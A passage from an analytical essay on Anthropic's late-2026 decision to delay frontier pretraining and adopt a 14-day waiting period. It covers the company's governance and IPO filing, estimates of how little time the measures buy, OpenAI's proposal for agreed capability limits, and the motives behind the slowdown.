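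The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, has the power to choose most of Anthropic's board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist hold four of its five seats, and the fifth is empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

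The arrangement could still make Anthropic more cautious. If racing added $1 trillion to the company's value, the average founder would gain about $13 billion with their current stake, but less than $3 billion after giving away 80 percent of their shares. The pledge therefore weakens the founders' financial reason to race, and the voting structure prevents impatient shareholders from forcing them to. But the voting structure would protect the founders just as well if they decided to race because they wanted power or distrusted their rivals.

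### What Anthropic told investors about competition

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", or use AI to build better AI, and the company told investors it would lose to rivals if it failed. This is close to the 2023 forecast, except that the decisive advantage now comes from automating research rather than from having the best model in a particular year. Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

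He thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. It did warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty leaves the company a lot of discretion. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), ABC News expects pressure for profits to test the company's commitment.

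Some of that pressure comes from Anthropic's spending commitments. An amendment in early November disclosed $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would take about 13 years to bring in as much as it has promised to spend, so it has to keep growing quickly. It had $131 billion on hand even before the offering, so it can easily afford to wait a few weeks, but it could not as easily afford a pause of several years.

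### The delay and Amodei's reasons for it

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the early part of training in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. It was due to begin in November and will now begin in January at the earliest. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard than it had yet reached for protecting the model from theft and making sure it behaves as intended. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

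At the same time, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to work on alignment and related projects, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, though customers can still use existing models. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this waiting period an experiment and proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days.

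Amodei describes these steps as continuing a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and competition for talent pushes other labs to copy it. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

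Amodei rejects a complete halt because he thinks it is infeasible, would delay great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had already argued that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and that labs must slow down so precautions can catch up.

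### How much time the measures buy

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. He thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, and a run that starts in January can probably use better methods than one that started in November.

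The same group's model, used in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), suggests that waiting periods would delay superintelligence more. The estimates for waiting periods assume that they stay in force the whole time AI is speeding up its own development.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
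| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
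| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Even a 60-day wait gains only about four months, because researchers keep using their best existing model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals fall short of his own goal. All these figures come from one model of how AI progress might accelerate, so they could all be wrong in the same way.

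Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says Amodei's offer is like slowing to 85.

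These criticisms are fair if the question is whether Anthropic has made advanced AI much safer. But a delay can also show other labs that slowing down is possible, and it can let Anthropic learn how a waiting period works in practice, which Lifland counts as a benefit.

### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

On the same day, OpenAI proposed another way to slow down. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before exceeding one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

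OpenAI's proposal requires nothing of it until other labs accept, whereas Anthropic had already delayed its own training. The proposal could still be sincere. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to help develop tools for slowing down together. If they are right, an agreement could achieve much more than one company's restraint.

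Such an agreement needs a measure that every lab trusts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Relying on it would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint depends on firms being able to see each other's progress, so a measure that labs could game would seriously weaken the agreement.

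### Why Anthropic slowed down

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic's leaders are worried and were willing to give something up. Moving 100 specialists away from capabilities work is a sacrifice, and holding back new models could cost the company revenue. Anthropic also went further on its own than Mowshowitz had expected based on its filing a month earlier.

However, some of this caution also serves the company. A thief who copied a model could erase much of Anthropic's lead, so better security protects its most valuable property. The delay may also free up chips, which Anthropic was so short of that it spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter. There is no evidence that this was the reason for the delay, but the extra chips would reduce what Anthropic loses by waiting. If Lifland's estimate is right, most of the research continues during the delay, so it does little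 to hurt Anthropic or to improve safety.

Anthropic priced the offering on November 18, and Amodei announced the training delay twelve days later. That timing doesn't fit the suspicion that the delay was an easy way to make the company look responsible before it sold shares. The founders' pledge and the September essay did come before the sale and may have helped it. Founders and employees who can't sell their shares yet also gain from a good reputation and a high share price.

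Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day the delay was announced, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). The rise is weak evidence about whether investors thought the delay would deprive Anthropic of a permanent lead. That belief should have lowered the price, but the price had already swung by more than $30 in its first three days of trading.

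Perhaps Anthropic can slow down because it is ahead. That fits the Armstrong model, in which a leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is large compared with its rival's enmity. Karpf, writing before the delay, accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but objected to letting the leading company help decide how fast everyone should go. His objection applies better to the proposed legislation than to the delay, because a speed limit for everyone could keep Anthropic ahead, whereas delaying alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

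Amodei thinks every lab should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, but Anthropic, acting alone, waits 14. The gap gives a rough idea of how strongly competition constrains the company. Competition may not explain all of it, since starting with a short trial would be reasonable anyway, but a lab that did not mind falling behind could adopt the longer wait now.

The pretraining delay will be a harder test if Anthropic has not met its new standard by January and a rival is about to release a better model. A six-week delay does little harm to a lab's competitive position when labs are a few months apart. If Anthropic kept waiting while it fell behind, that would be much stronger evidence that its leaders care more about safety than about being first.
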